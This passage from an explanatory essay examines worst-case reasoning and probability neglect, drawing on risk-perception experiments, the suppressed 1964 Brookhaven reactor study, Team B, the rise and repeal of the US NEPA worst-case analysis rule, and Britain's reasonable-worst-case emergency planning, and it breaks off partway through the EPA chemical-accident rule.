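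The result fits Sunstein's theory, but it is weak evidence. With about 20 students in each cell of the table, one student who ticked $800 instead of $0 would have moved an average by around $40. The highest answer available was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not offer ten times that for the larger one. Even the students who read the plain description offered far less than ten times as much for the larger risk, perhaps because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand.

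In a better-known experiment, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine facing either a 1% or a 99% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. The median was $7 for the 1% chance and $10 for the 99% chance. Other participants answered the same question about losing $20, and their medians were $1 and $18. The odds therefore had a large effect on what people would pay to avoid losing money, but little effect on what they would pay to avoid a shock.

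In another of their studies, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, but when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this study with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original paper's experiments. The failed replication tested a pleasant prize, so it doesn't refute the result about shocks, but it is a good reason to want more evidence.

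### Real shocks and unpleasant drugs

Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave people real shocks. They first raised the voltage until each of their 37 participants could bear no more, and used that maximum to set a scale of weaker shocks. Participants then made 60 choices between a stronger, less likely shock and a weaker, more likely one. To measure how much the odds mattered, the researchers used a standard formula for the weight w that a person gives to a probability p:

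w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A γ of 1 means that a person takes probabilities at face value. A lower γ means giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The median γ was 0.685, close to the 0.69 and 0.70 that earlier researchers had found for imaginary losses of money. With a γ of 0.685, a 1-in-6 chance gets a weight of about 0.23 and a 5-in-6 chance about 0.70. The typical participant thus gave about three times as much weight to a shock that was five times as likely, and so did not neglect probability.

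This counts against the idea that pain is especially likely to make people ignore probability. But the participants had already been through 120 trials and knew exactly how the shocks felt, whereas a feared catastrophe is usually something nobody has experienced. The experiment also included no probability below 1 in 6, and most feared catastrophes are much less likely than that.

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of imaginary drugs that might cause these effects, and between pairs of gambles that might cost them the amounts they had named.

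Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a student who compares expected values takes the second drug. A student who follows maximin takes the first, because fever is less bad than insomnia.

Maximin best described the choices of 5% of the 40 students when only money was at stake, and 45% when the choices involved side effects. When the researchers repeated the study with 96 students, the figures were 21% for money and 76% for side effects. In the repeat, the students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities, so the researchers could count how often they looked. The students opened the probability boxes about 5.5 times per choice for money and 4 times for side effects, so they did not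 entirely ignore the probabilities of side effects, even if they gave them little weight.

The contrast shrank when *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) compared maximin with a more flexible model in which people use probabilities but distort them. Among students who saw the side effects without prices, maximin best described the choices of 31% and the flexible model those of 29%. Neither model did better than guessing for the other 40%. When the same students chose between losses of money, maximin was not the best description for any of them.

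Fear may not be the whole explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability, since both are numbers, but have no obvious way to take 10% of a bout of insomnia. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of their students the prices those students had put on the side effects, but students chose in much the same way with or without the prices. Their choices also depended less on the odds when the possible losses of money were large enough to upset them. Both results suggest that emotion itself matters. *Money does not stink* found a similar effect with real outcomes, since participants were less sensitive to probabilities when gambling with unpleasant odors than with money.

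These experiments support a weaker claim than Sunstein's. Upsetting outcomes make people less sensitive to probability. Even when the experimenters had told them the odds, a substantial minority, sometimes a majority, chose as though they were looking only at the worst outcome. So when a frightened committee reports that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, it is worth checking whether anyone has tried.

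### Treating the worst as certain or as impossible

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) says that people who reason from worst cases imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He argues that this considers only half of the costs and benefits, and can support any position or its opposite. For example, if we build a nuclear plant, it could melt down, and if we don't, a power shortage could bring down society. He adds that fear determines which of these stories people accept. In his view, people accept stories about terrorism and threats to children more readily than stories about a gradual loss of privacy because they would make better movies.

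Schneier's description doesn't fit every use of a worst case. Someone who pays a modest premium to insure a house isn't acting as if it will certainly burn down. But the mistake he describes is real and expensive. Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a program would certainly prevent it. The program saves $1 million on average. An official who treats the disaster as certain would pay up to $1 billion for the program and could waste $999 million.

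The reverse mistake is to treat a real danger as impossible. Three weeks before Schneier's essay appeared, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. One reader replied to him that the oil industry had dismissed such a disaster as unthinkable when it was perhaps inevitable.

Both mistakes replace a probability with one or zero. They are equally costly when the chance of disaster is one half, but in the example, ignoring the danger loses only $1 million on average, much less than the official could waste by treating it as certain. The average loss greatly understates the harm of ignoring a danger if society could not recover from the disaster.

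The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. The same person can make both mistakes at different times. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people would pay more for a vaccine that fully protects against one of two equally dangerous diseases than for one that halves the danger from both, though both vaccines would save the same number of lives. This preference for eliminating a worry favors bans over partial measures that might prevent as many deaths for less money.

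It is sometimes reasonable, however, to depart from multiplying probability by harm. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman compares two power sources in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004). One kills 50 people a year in scattered accidents. The other has a 1% chance of wiping out a town of 50,000 within ten years, which also averages 50 deaths a year. He thinks any sane society would prefer the first, because losing a whole community is worse than losing the same number of people one at a time.

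That is a judgment about values, and we can distinguish it from probability neglect. Someone who thinks the destruction of a town is ten times as bad as the separate deaths will pay more to prevent it, but will still pay much more to remove a 10% chance than a 1% chance. Paying the same for both would be probability neglect.

### How silence and reassurance cause alarm

Officials and companies often try to prevent overreaction by saying little about the worst case or by stressing how unlikely it is. Sandman thinks this usually backfires. In his view, most people are torn between how terrible a worst case would be and how improbable it is, and they focus on whichever side they hear less about. He compares this to a seesaw. If a company insists that an explosion is too unlikely to worry about, its neighbors reply that it would be too awful to bear.

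His main example is an American regulation that requires factories to work out their worst possible accident and tell their neighbors about it. Managers who emphasized the low probability often ended up negotiating bitterly over how to reduce a one-in-a-million risk to zero. Others showed their neighbors a map of the toxic cloud and emphasized how many people it could kill. After a stunned silence, somebody would usually ask whether such an accident wasn't very unlikely.

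These are a consultant's recollections, and he may remember his successes best, but some research is consistent with them. When the American chemical industry was worrying about the new disclosure rules, the National Institute for Chemical Studies looked at how such discussions affected communities. It found that neighbors became calmer when they heard what to do in an emergency and what the emergency services would do. Discussing the worst case also lowered their estimates of how likely it was. This doesn't show that disclosure alone calms people, because the neighbors also heard about the emergency plans.

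Technical language can conceal a worst case from the public. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, officials feared, wrongly as it turned out, that a hydrogen bubble might explode and cause a meltdown. They told reporters this in such complicated language that the reporters thought they were denying the danger. The public learned of it when an official elsewhere leaked it to the Associated Press.

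The same habits can leave people too calm. In 2004, health agencies were trying to warn the world about a possible bird flu "pandemic", but Sandman suspected that millions of people did not know the word could mean millions of deaths. Reporters had not sensationalized the story. He thought the problem was apathy, and urged the agencies to describe closed schools, drug shortages and the difficulty of disposing of bodies.

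Sandman's advice also works for people with less admirable aims. A company that wants its neighbors to stop worrying can dwell on the catastrophe and let them talk themselves out of their fear, whether or not that fear is justified. Sandman acknowledges that some people may find the technique too manipulative, but responds that it leads people toward a truth with two sides. That response is fair only if the company is also honest about the probability.

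### Where interests enter

Someone with a stake in the result can influence a worst-case analysis at several points:

1. **Scenario:** Whoever chooses the disaster can leave out the most damaging one. The American rule on factory accidents exempted sabotage and terrorism, although, as Sandman points out, many of the most devastating disasters are deliberate.
2. **Assumptions:** The result can depend on how much poison escapes, which way the wind blows and whether the safety equipment works.
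3. **Assessors:** People who appoint a panel often know its members' opinions in advance, and sometimes the assessors are judging their own work, as physicists do when they assess the safety of their experiments.
4. **Timing:** An agency can order a study shortly before a vote, or postpone an unwelcome one until after it.
5. **Publication:** An agency can withhold the figures, publish a summary without them, or put them in an appendix that few people will read.

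The interest need not be financial. A reader who worked in information technology commented on Schneier's essay that employees who imagine a worst case and guard against it have done their job and won't get fired. Nobody holds them responsible for the work their precautions prevent. Industries also lobby over the rules, including the American rule that once required agencies to analyze worst cases.

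### The reactor study that stayed in the files

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a study of reactor accidents. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had considered a fairly small reactor about 30 miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of its radioactive fission products escaped, killing 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage.

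Those figures were alarming, but they also helped the nuclear industry. No insurer would cover such a loss, so companies could argue that they would not build reactors unless Congress limited their liability. Congress did so later that year in the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability at $560 million per accident, most of it covered by the government.

The act was due to expire in 1967. In 1964, as Congress prepared to consider an extension, the commission asked Brookhaven to update the study. By then, utilities were planning reactors several times larger. Commission officials hoped that better safety systems would make the new results more reassuring, but the Brookhaven researchers again assumed that the safety systems had failed. Their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, and they thought the contaminated area could be as large as Pennsylvania.

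The commission did not publish the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress that a major accident was very unlikely but could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated. He did not give the new figures. Congress extended the act that year. Utilities and reactor manufacturers benefited, and so did the commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The commission could have published the figures with a warning that the researchers could not say how likely the worst case was. Officials instead kept them back, which they could defend on the grounds that the public might mistake the worst case for a forecast. The commission released the documents in 1973, after lawyers had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and critics of nuclear power could then present them as evidence of a cover-up.

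Later accidents suggest that the unpublished study was too pessimistic about deaths but not about financial cost or contaminated land. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but very little of the dangerous material escaped. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months, and estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. It left measurable contamination over an area larger than Pennsylvania, though the reactor lacked the strong containment building American plants have. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, including dismantling the reactors. Brookhaven's estimate of $17 billion would have been about $130 billion in 2016 prices.

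The commission's assurance that accidents were very unlikely has not held up as well. Core-damage accidents have been far more frequent than the 1975 study that Hansson examined predicted. Most did far less harm than Brookhaven's worst case, so their number does not show how likely that worst case was.

### Team B

The second case involves people who gained from making a threat look larger. By the mid-1970s, some American officials and academics thought the Central Intelligence Agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some reason to, because the agency had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let groups of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as his analysts. The group assigned to Soviet strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

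The choice of assessors made the conclusion easy to predict. The members wrote in their report that the organizers had deliberately selected people with a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agency's, and nobody appointed a team with a less somber view. Pipes and another member, Paul Nitze, also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which began campaigning for higher military spending that November. The team's conclusions reached the press in December, shortly before Jimmy Carter became president. They helped people who wanted a larger military budget and opposed arms control agreements with Moscow.

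Team B accused the agency of paying too much attention to Soviet equipment and too little to Soviet intentions. Its members assumed that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and that it believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and they interpreted ambiguous evidence accordingly. They expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235.

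Team B's treatment of submarines was stranger. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without sound. Team B found this absence hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

A little arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that the system exists, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance they would have missed it. If it doesn't exist, they will certainly find nothing. Once they have looked and found nothing, the probability that it exists is:

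(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 11%

In this example, the failure to find anything has nearly halved the probability that the system exists. It is therefore weak evidence of absence, contrary to former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remark, quoted by Schneier, that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Finding nothing could raise the probability only if analysts were more likely to find nothing when the system existed than when it didn't.

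A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Team B had represented only one part of the range of opinion. But the CIA's own analysts also erred toward alarm. A 1989 internal review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had almost always overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its long-range nuclear forces. Team B's influence may have made this worse, but it can't explain the errors that began before Team B was formed in 1976.

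### What an interest proves

When a worst case helps the person presenting it, or a reassurance comes from someone who wants to go ahead, people should have somebody else check the claim rather than assume it is false. Suppose a company would call its reactor safe whether it was or not. Its statement is then evidence of neither safety nor danger, so a listener who thought there was a 5% chance of a serious defect should still think so.

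A claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. The Brookhaven researchers were working for an agency that wanted lower figures, so their higher ones are hard to dismiss as advocacy. The best person to check an interested party's assumptions is often someone who would gain if those assumptions were wrong, as long as that person can see the calculations. The commission decided not to publish, which made such a check impossible for eight years.

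Even a biased argument can have a true conclusion. Team B reasoned badly about Soviet submarine detection, but some Soviet attack submarines of that era did carry sensors designed to detect the wakes of other submarines without using sound. There is no sign that these sensors let the Soviet navy reliably find American missile submarines, which would have mattered most. Knowing Team B's motives could not have settled whether they did, because that required evidence about the sensors.

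## How American law and British emergency planning define the worst case

A government can make a worst case harder to slant by setting rules for how officials choose it. The United States once required federal agencies to describe a worst case when they lacked important information about a project's environmental effects. Britain writes a "reasonable worst case" for each major emergency it prepares for. American factories that store dangerous chemicals must also work out a worst case, but the regulations specify most of the scenario.

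### The American rule of 1978

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, to write binding regulations, and it issued them the next year.

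One regulation told agencies what to do when they lacked information about possible harm. The Federal Register (1986) reprints the text, which required an agency to take these steps:

1. State what information is missing.
2. Obtain it, if it is essential to choosing between the alternatives and the cost is not exorbitant.
3. If the cost is exorbitant, or if the information is important and nobody knows how to get it, weigh the need for the project against the harm it might do.
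4. If the project still goes ahead, include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case is.

This differed from maximin because an agency could describe a terrible worst case and still approve the project, as long as officials and the public knew what they might be accepting. The agency also had to address probability, so readers had less reason to treat the worst case as certain.

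The Council's guidance from 1981 gave the example of a cooling facility that might suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency would have to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. According to the same guidance, which the Ninth Circuit's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984) quotes, agencies should also describe a range of likelier but less drastic events. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states.)

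A lack of knowledge, rather than the size of the danger, triggered the requirement for a worst-case analysis. *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* (Rosenbaum, 1984) explains that a dam might not need one, even if its collapse would be catastrophic, as long as the agency already understood the consequences. Ordinary logging might need one. For example, the Forest Service assumed it could prevent an Oregon timber harvest from causing landslides that destroy spawning grounds, although its earlier attempts had failed. A court ordered it to disclose the uncertainty and analyze the worst case.

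An appeals court first applied the rule in 1983, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, a case about a proposed oil port at Galveston, Texas. The court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyze the loss of a tanker's entire cargo, even though such a loss was very unlikely and the Corps could predict the path of spilled oil for only 24 hours.

### Herbicides in Oregon

Everyone in the Galveston case agreed that a tanker could spill its oil, but the Ninth Circuit's *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983) dealt with uncertainty about whether the feared harm was real.

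The Bureau of Land Management sprayed forests near Medford, Oregon, every year to kill plants that competed with the timber. In 1978 it published an impact statement covering ten years of spraying with 14 herbicides. The statement discussed the human health effects of only one, Silvex, and noted that the others had no known adverse effects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later suspended the use of Silvex, and the Bureau kept spraying the others.

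A group of people who lived near or used the forests sued in 1979. One of the Bureau's experts admitted that scientists were unsure whether the herbicide 2,4-D caused cancer. The trial judge stopped the spraying until the Bureau analyzed the worst case.

On appeal, the Bureau argued that it had to consider only reasonably likely harms. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the rule required agencies to give the "probability or improbability" of the worst case and so plainly covered improbable ones. If the safe dose might be very low or might not exist, serious harm was possible and the Bureau had to analyze it.

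The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Lawyers for the U.S. Department of Justice complained in their *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984) that agencies would now have to analyze every remote harm they could not prove impossible. They pointed out that the court in the Galveston case had let the Corps ignore fantasies with no firm basis in evidence. The citizens' group agreed that agencies could ignore frivolous possibilities. So the two sides disagreed about whether scientists' uncertainty was enough to make cancer a serious possibility, or whether somebody first had to produce evidence of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

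In response to the trial judge's decision, the Bureau had written a worst-case analysis for another Oregon district, in which it assumed that some level of exposure was safe. In *Save Our Ecosystems*, the Ninth Circuit found this inadequate. As Rosenbaum explains, an agency doing an ordinary health study can choose between competing scientific opinions, but in a worst-case study it could make an assumption only if every worse assumption was unreasonable. The evidence was so mixed that a scientist could reasonably believe no dose was safe, so the Bureau had to assume that none was.

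Such an assumption doesn't always lead to an alarming number. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on spraying in which most residents and visitors would receive less than one ten-thousandth of the dose that had caused illness in laboratory studies. If the laboratory dose gave cancer to 1 animal in 10, and the danger to people falls in proportion to the dose, each person's chance of cancer would be below 1 in 100,000, or less than half an expected case among 50,000 people. If low doses are safe, the number is zero. An official who sees both figures can tell how much the scientific dispute affects the estimate.

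In the Forest Service's much more dramatic worst case in that report, a helicopter accidentally sprayed someone who then drank tainted water, ate tainted food and walked through the sprayed area. That person could be in significant danger, though a spokesman called such exposure rare. An impact statement could usefully include both this calculation for the most heavily exposed person and the other one for a whole population.

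The lawsuits stopped herbicide spraying over large areas. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Northwest Coal. for Altern. to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1987), the judge recalled that in March 1984 he had halted all herbicide spraying by the Forest Service in its Pacific Northwest region, and by the Bureau in Oregon, until they completed a worst-case analysis. The Forest Service also stopped spraying in California. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985), a court rejected a worst-case analysis of spraying against gypsy moths because it was too technical for the public to follow.

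The question about 2,4-D was still unsettled in 2015, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the chemical as possibly carcinogenic to humans, citing inadequate evidence from people and limited evidence from animals. An agency that had waited for certainty before spraying would have waited more than 30 years. The lack of proof of harm was also no better reason to assume 2,4-D was safe in 2015 than it had been in 1983.

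### Who wanted the rule repealed, and why

Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, reports that the Council received a private petition to amend the rule, along with many requests from federal agencies. The Council first tried to narrow the rule by proposing guidance in 1983 that would have excused agencies from analyzing extremely unlikely effects. Critics objected that this would exclude unlikely catastrophes, and the Council withdrew the proposal.

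The Council then asked the public for advice and received 161 responses, including 68 from business and industry, 33 from public interest groups and 23 from federal agencies (Federal Register, 1985). Most respondents cited problems with the rule, but a minority felt strongly that the Council should leave it alone.

The best known of the Council's reasons for repeal was that the task had no limit, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the rule could be limited in practice. Rosenbaum had already suggested that an agency needn't add complications that would give the decision-maker no useful information, and the Galveston court had limited the duty to reasonable speculation.

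The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, also criticized the rule. He wrote that it had no visible connection to the fields that had developed rational ways of dealing with uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis." This criticism is harder to answer because the rule did not say how many things should go wrong at once or which experts an agency should believe. As a result, agencies often learned what they should have done only after losing in court.

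The Council also argued that the lawsuits forced agencies to spend time and money on studies that officials did not find useful. Its main example was *Save Our Ecosystems*. By the Council's account, the Bureau had to assume in that case that herbicides caused cancer, even though no credible data supported this. That was the Bureau's position, but Rosenbaum describes the evidence as conflicting, and the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that a few studies, which the Bureau had considered and rejected as not credible, had pointed to harm.

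One commenter suggested that agencies were resisting the rule because they did not want to admit the harm their favorite programs might do. The Council replied that it considered worst-case analysis flawed but not impossible. The agencies that had lost in court certainly had an interest in repeal, as did businesses seeking federal permits, but Slovic's complaint about the missing method doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

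### Credible evidence instead of a worst case

The final version, which the Federal Register published in April 1986, still required agencies to disclose missing information and to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If an agency could not obtain it, the agency now had to explain in the impact statement why the information mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm using methods that scientists generally accept.

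Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture, and stayed within the "rule of reason." Courts use that phrase to mean that an agency must make reasonable forecasts but need not "foresee the unforeseeable," because the law does not demand the impossible. These conditions are a legal version of the plausibility threshold that philosophers use.

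The Council declined to define credible evidence further because agencies' projects varied so much. It required agencies to report responsible opposing views and not just the theory that suited them, but after doing so they could decide for themselves which view to accept. The old rule had required the Bureau to work out what would follow if the scientists with the more worrying findings were right. Now the Bureau could summarize their studies, explain why it found other studies more convincing, and go ahead.

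The Council also dropped the requirement that agencies say how probable the harm was, though it encouraged them to include reliable estimates. Dropping the requirement seems a mistake, because even "very unlikely, but nobody can say how unlikely" would help a reader who has just learned about a possible catastrophe.

The Federal Register shows that the Council expected the new approach to do more to prevent disasters like the one in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984. Such an accident passes the test because chemists know what the gas does to people and engineers know how tanks fail. The test is much weaker against a danger that nobody has studied. If a new chemical harms people in a way no laboratory has looked for, the agency can truthfully report that there is no credible evidence to summarize.

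The rule also applied only to full impact statements. In 2009 federal officials exempted BP's plan for its Macondo well from a detailed environmental review, so nobody had to apply the test to the kind of blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig there a year later.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after the repeal. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had merely written down what earlier court decisions already required, so the Council could not remove the duty. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service was unsure how the resort would affect a herd of mule deer, and the Ninth Circuit had told it to analyze the worst case if it could not make a reasoned assessment.

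In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this view. They accepted that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe possible harm despite substantial uncertainty, but found that none had required a worst-case analysis. The old rule may have been a permissible way to apply the act, but the act didn't require it. The justices held that courts should defer to the new rule because the Council on Environmental Quality had made the change for good reasons after considerable criticism.

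The decision also shows that a worst-case analysis could not have forced the Forest Service to reject the resort. The justices wrote that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." Once the Forest Service had properly studied the effects, it could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

Shortly before the decision, Masterman, a former EPA official, had argued that compulsory worst-case analysis would harm the environment. Agencies would spend their limited resources defending their worst cases and neglect better methods, such as formal risk assessment. Officials could then justifiably give the worst-case analyses little weight because they were mostly guesswork. She was probably right about some of the more elaborate scenarios. But her argument is weaker when experts disagree and nobody can produce a trustworthy probability, because analysts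 doing a formal risk assessment then have to use one side's numbers.

### What remains since 2025

The 1986 test lasted, with small changes, for almost 40 years. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order telling the Council to write binding regulations. The Council concluded that it no longer had the authority to maintain the regulations and withdrew them all, effective April 11, 2025.

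The act itself remains, and since Congress amended it in 2023, it has required agencies to discuss "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects and to use reliable data. An agency deciding how detailed a review a project needs must do new research only if the results are essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are not unreasonable. That language closely resembles the second step of the 1978 rule.

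But the act doesn't say whether an improbable catastrophe counts as reasonably foreseeable, a question the 1986 regulation had settled. The answer now depends on each agency's procedures and on older court decisions, which still require agencies to describe possible harm when they are uncertain about it. However, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how much detail an impact statement needs. An agency that leaves out a remote disaster is therefore less likely to lose in court than it was in 1983.

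Daniel Farber, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed more definite methods than either American rule for analyzing catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown. One applies when several credible models give different results. The analyst works out how each option would do under the most and least favorable models, then takes a weighted average of the two results. The weight reflects how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. This is the Hurwicz criterion applied to the forecasts of models rather than to single outcomes.

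Suppose one credible model implies that spraying will cause no cancers and another implies that it will cause 20. An official who gives the worse model a weight of 0.7 would count the program as causing 14 cancers and compare that with the value of the extra timber. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the impact statement would have included the estimate of 20, while the 1986 rule would have allowed the Bureau to rely on the estimate of zero. With Farber's method, both models affect the result and the public can see the weight the official chose.

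Someone still has to decide which models are credible, so the argument about 2,4-D would continue. The method also needs models that produce numbers. Where none exist, Farber favors scenario planning, in which officials imagine several very different futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

American agencies wrote worst cases to inform decisions about individual projects, while the British government writes them to decide how much to prepare for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and dozens of other emergencies. It keeps the full results in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008.

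Each risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. The department responsible for the risk, such as the health department for pandemics, writes the scenario. Its officials describe what would happen, estimate the deaths, costs and disruption, and state their assumptions. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the process, then has government scientists and outside experts challenge the draft.

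Officials also estimate how likely the scenario is. For accidents and natural disasters they use historical data, models and expert judgment, and consider the next five years. For attacks they look two years ahead and consider whether anyone intends to carry out such an attack, whether they could, and how vulnerable the target is. The estimate determines a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance that the scenario occurs in the period |
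|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

This provides some protection against exaggeration, because a department that adds misfortunes to its scenario raises its impact score but should lower its likelihood score. Under the 1978 American rule, agencies also had to indicate the probability of their worst case, but they had no common scale for readers to compare worst cases.

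The choice of scenario can still hide most of a risk. Suppose a region could have three kinds of flood in the next five years:

| Flood | Chance | Likelihood score | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Very severe | 3% | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 1 | 3,000 | 3 |

If officials include only the very severe flood in the register, a reader sees a likelihood score of 3 and a toll of 100 deaths. That flood accounts for only three of the eight deaths expected on average. The register would not show that a smaller flood is much more likely, or that an extreme one could kill 30 times as many people. Officials could defend any of the three floods as the reasonable worst case, depending on what they consider highly unlikely.

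The department that writes the scenario usually also has to prepare for it, so it may prefer a disaster it can already handle or one that supports its request for money. Outside challengers can help only if they can question the choice of scenario as well as the figures in it.

The public can also mistake a reasonable worst case for a forecast. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, based on the assumption that 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. As evidence came in, it lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. The pandemic had killed 457 people in Britain by the following spring. The first figure was defensible for planning, because nobody knew in July how deadly the virus was. But newspapers had put that figure in their headlines, and a parliamentary committee later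 urged ministers to say more about the most probable outcome.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that officials had relied too heavily on single scenarios, especially pandemic influenza.

Britain's 2017 National Risk Register described an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. It treated other new infectious diseases separately, and suggested that an outbreak might cause several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new disease, but it spread on the scale of an influenza pandemic. By the end of 2023 it had contributed to more than 230,000 deaths in the United Kingdom.

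The influenza scenario was easily severe enough, since its upper figure was about three times the number of people Covid-19 killed, but it was too narrow. Officials had stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza but not against a coronavirus. Their 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they planned mainly for treating the sick and handling the dead. They had made few plans for large-scale testing and tracing, or for closing schools and businesses for months.

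The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each kind of risk and assess a wider range of scenarios instead. It also wanted officials to consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one, how several risks might combine, and how each would affect vulnerable people. It separately recommended that teams of outsiders challenge the official assumptions.

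The advice is sound, but following it would take more work. The 2023 register covered 89 risks, so three scenarios for each would mean writing, challenging and updating 267 scenarios. Hospital managers who need to know how many beds to plan for may also find one number more useful than three. Officials could limit the work by adding a scenario only when it would require different preparations. For example, they could add one for a virus that people spread before they have symptoms, but not for an influenza pandemic with 600,000 deaths instead of 750,000.

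By 2023 the government had already replaced its influenza scenario with a pandemic of an unspecified respiratory disease, in which half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. By then the register also briefly described variations on many of its scenarios.

The 2025 register, which appeared six months after the Inquiry's report, changed the timing of updates more than the method of assessment. Officials now update individual risks as the evidence changes instead of revising the whole assessment at once, which should help when a danger grows quickly. But each risk still has a single position on the register's chart of likelihood and impact, the feature the Inquiry most wanted to change. In July 2025 the government also published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually weaken a society and do not fit well into a scenario with a beginning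 and an end.

### Fixing the inputs in advance

The chemical-accident rule that Peter Sandman's clients had to explain to their neighbors leaves companies much less to decide. The EPA issued it in 1996. A company that stores more than a set amount of a listed chemical must calculate how far a worst-case release would spread and estimate how many people live within that distance. Section 68.25 of the regulations and the sections around it specify most of the inputs:

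- **Quantity:** The vessel or pipe that holds the most loses everything in it.
- **Toxic gases:** The whole quantity usually escapes within ten minutes.
- **Toxic liquids:** The liquid spills instantly and spreads into a pool one centimeter deep, unless something contains it.
- **Weather:** The air is very stable and the wind blows at only 1.5 meters per second, so the gas disperses slowly. A company can use other conditions only if local records show that the weather was never that bad in the previous three years.
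- **Safety equipment:** Walls and other passive barriers count if they would survive the accident. Alarms, sprinklers and anything else that needs power or a human operator do not.

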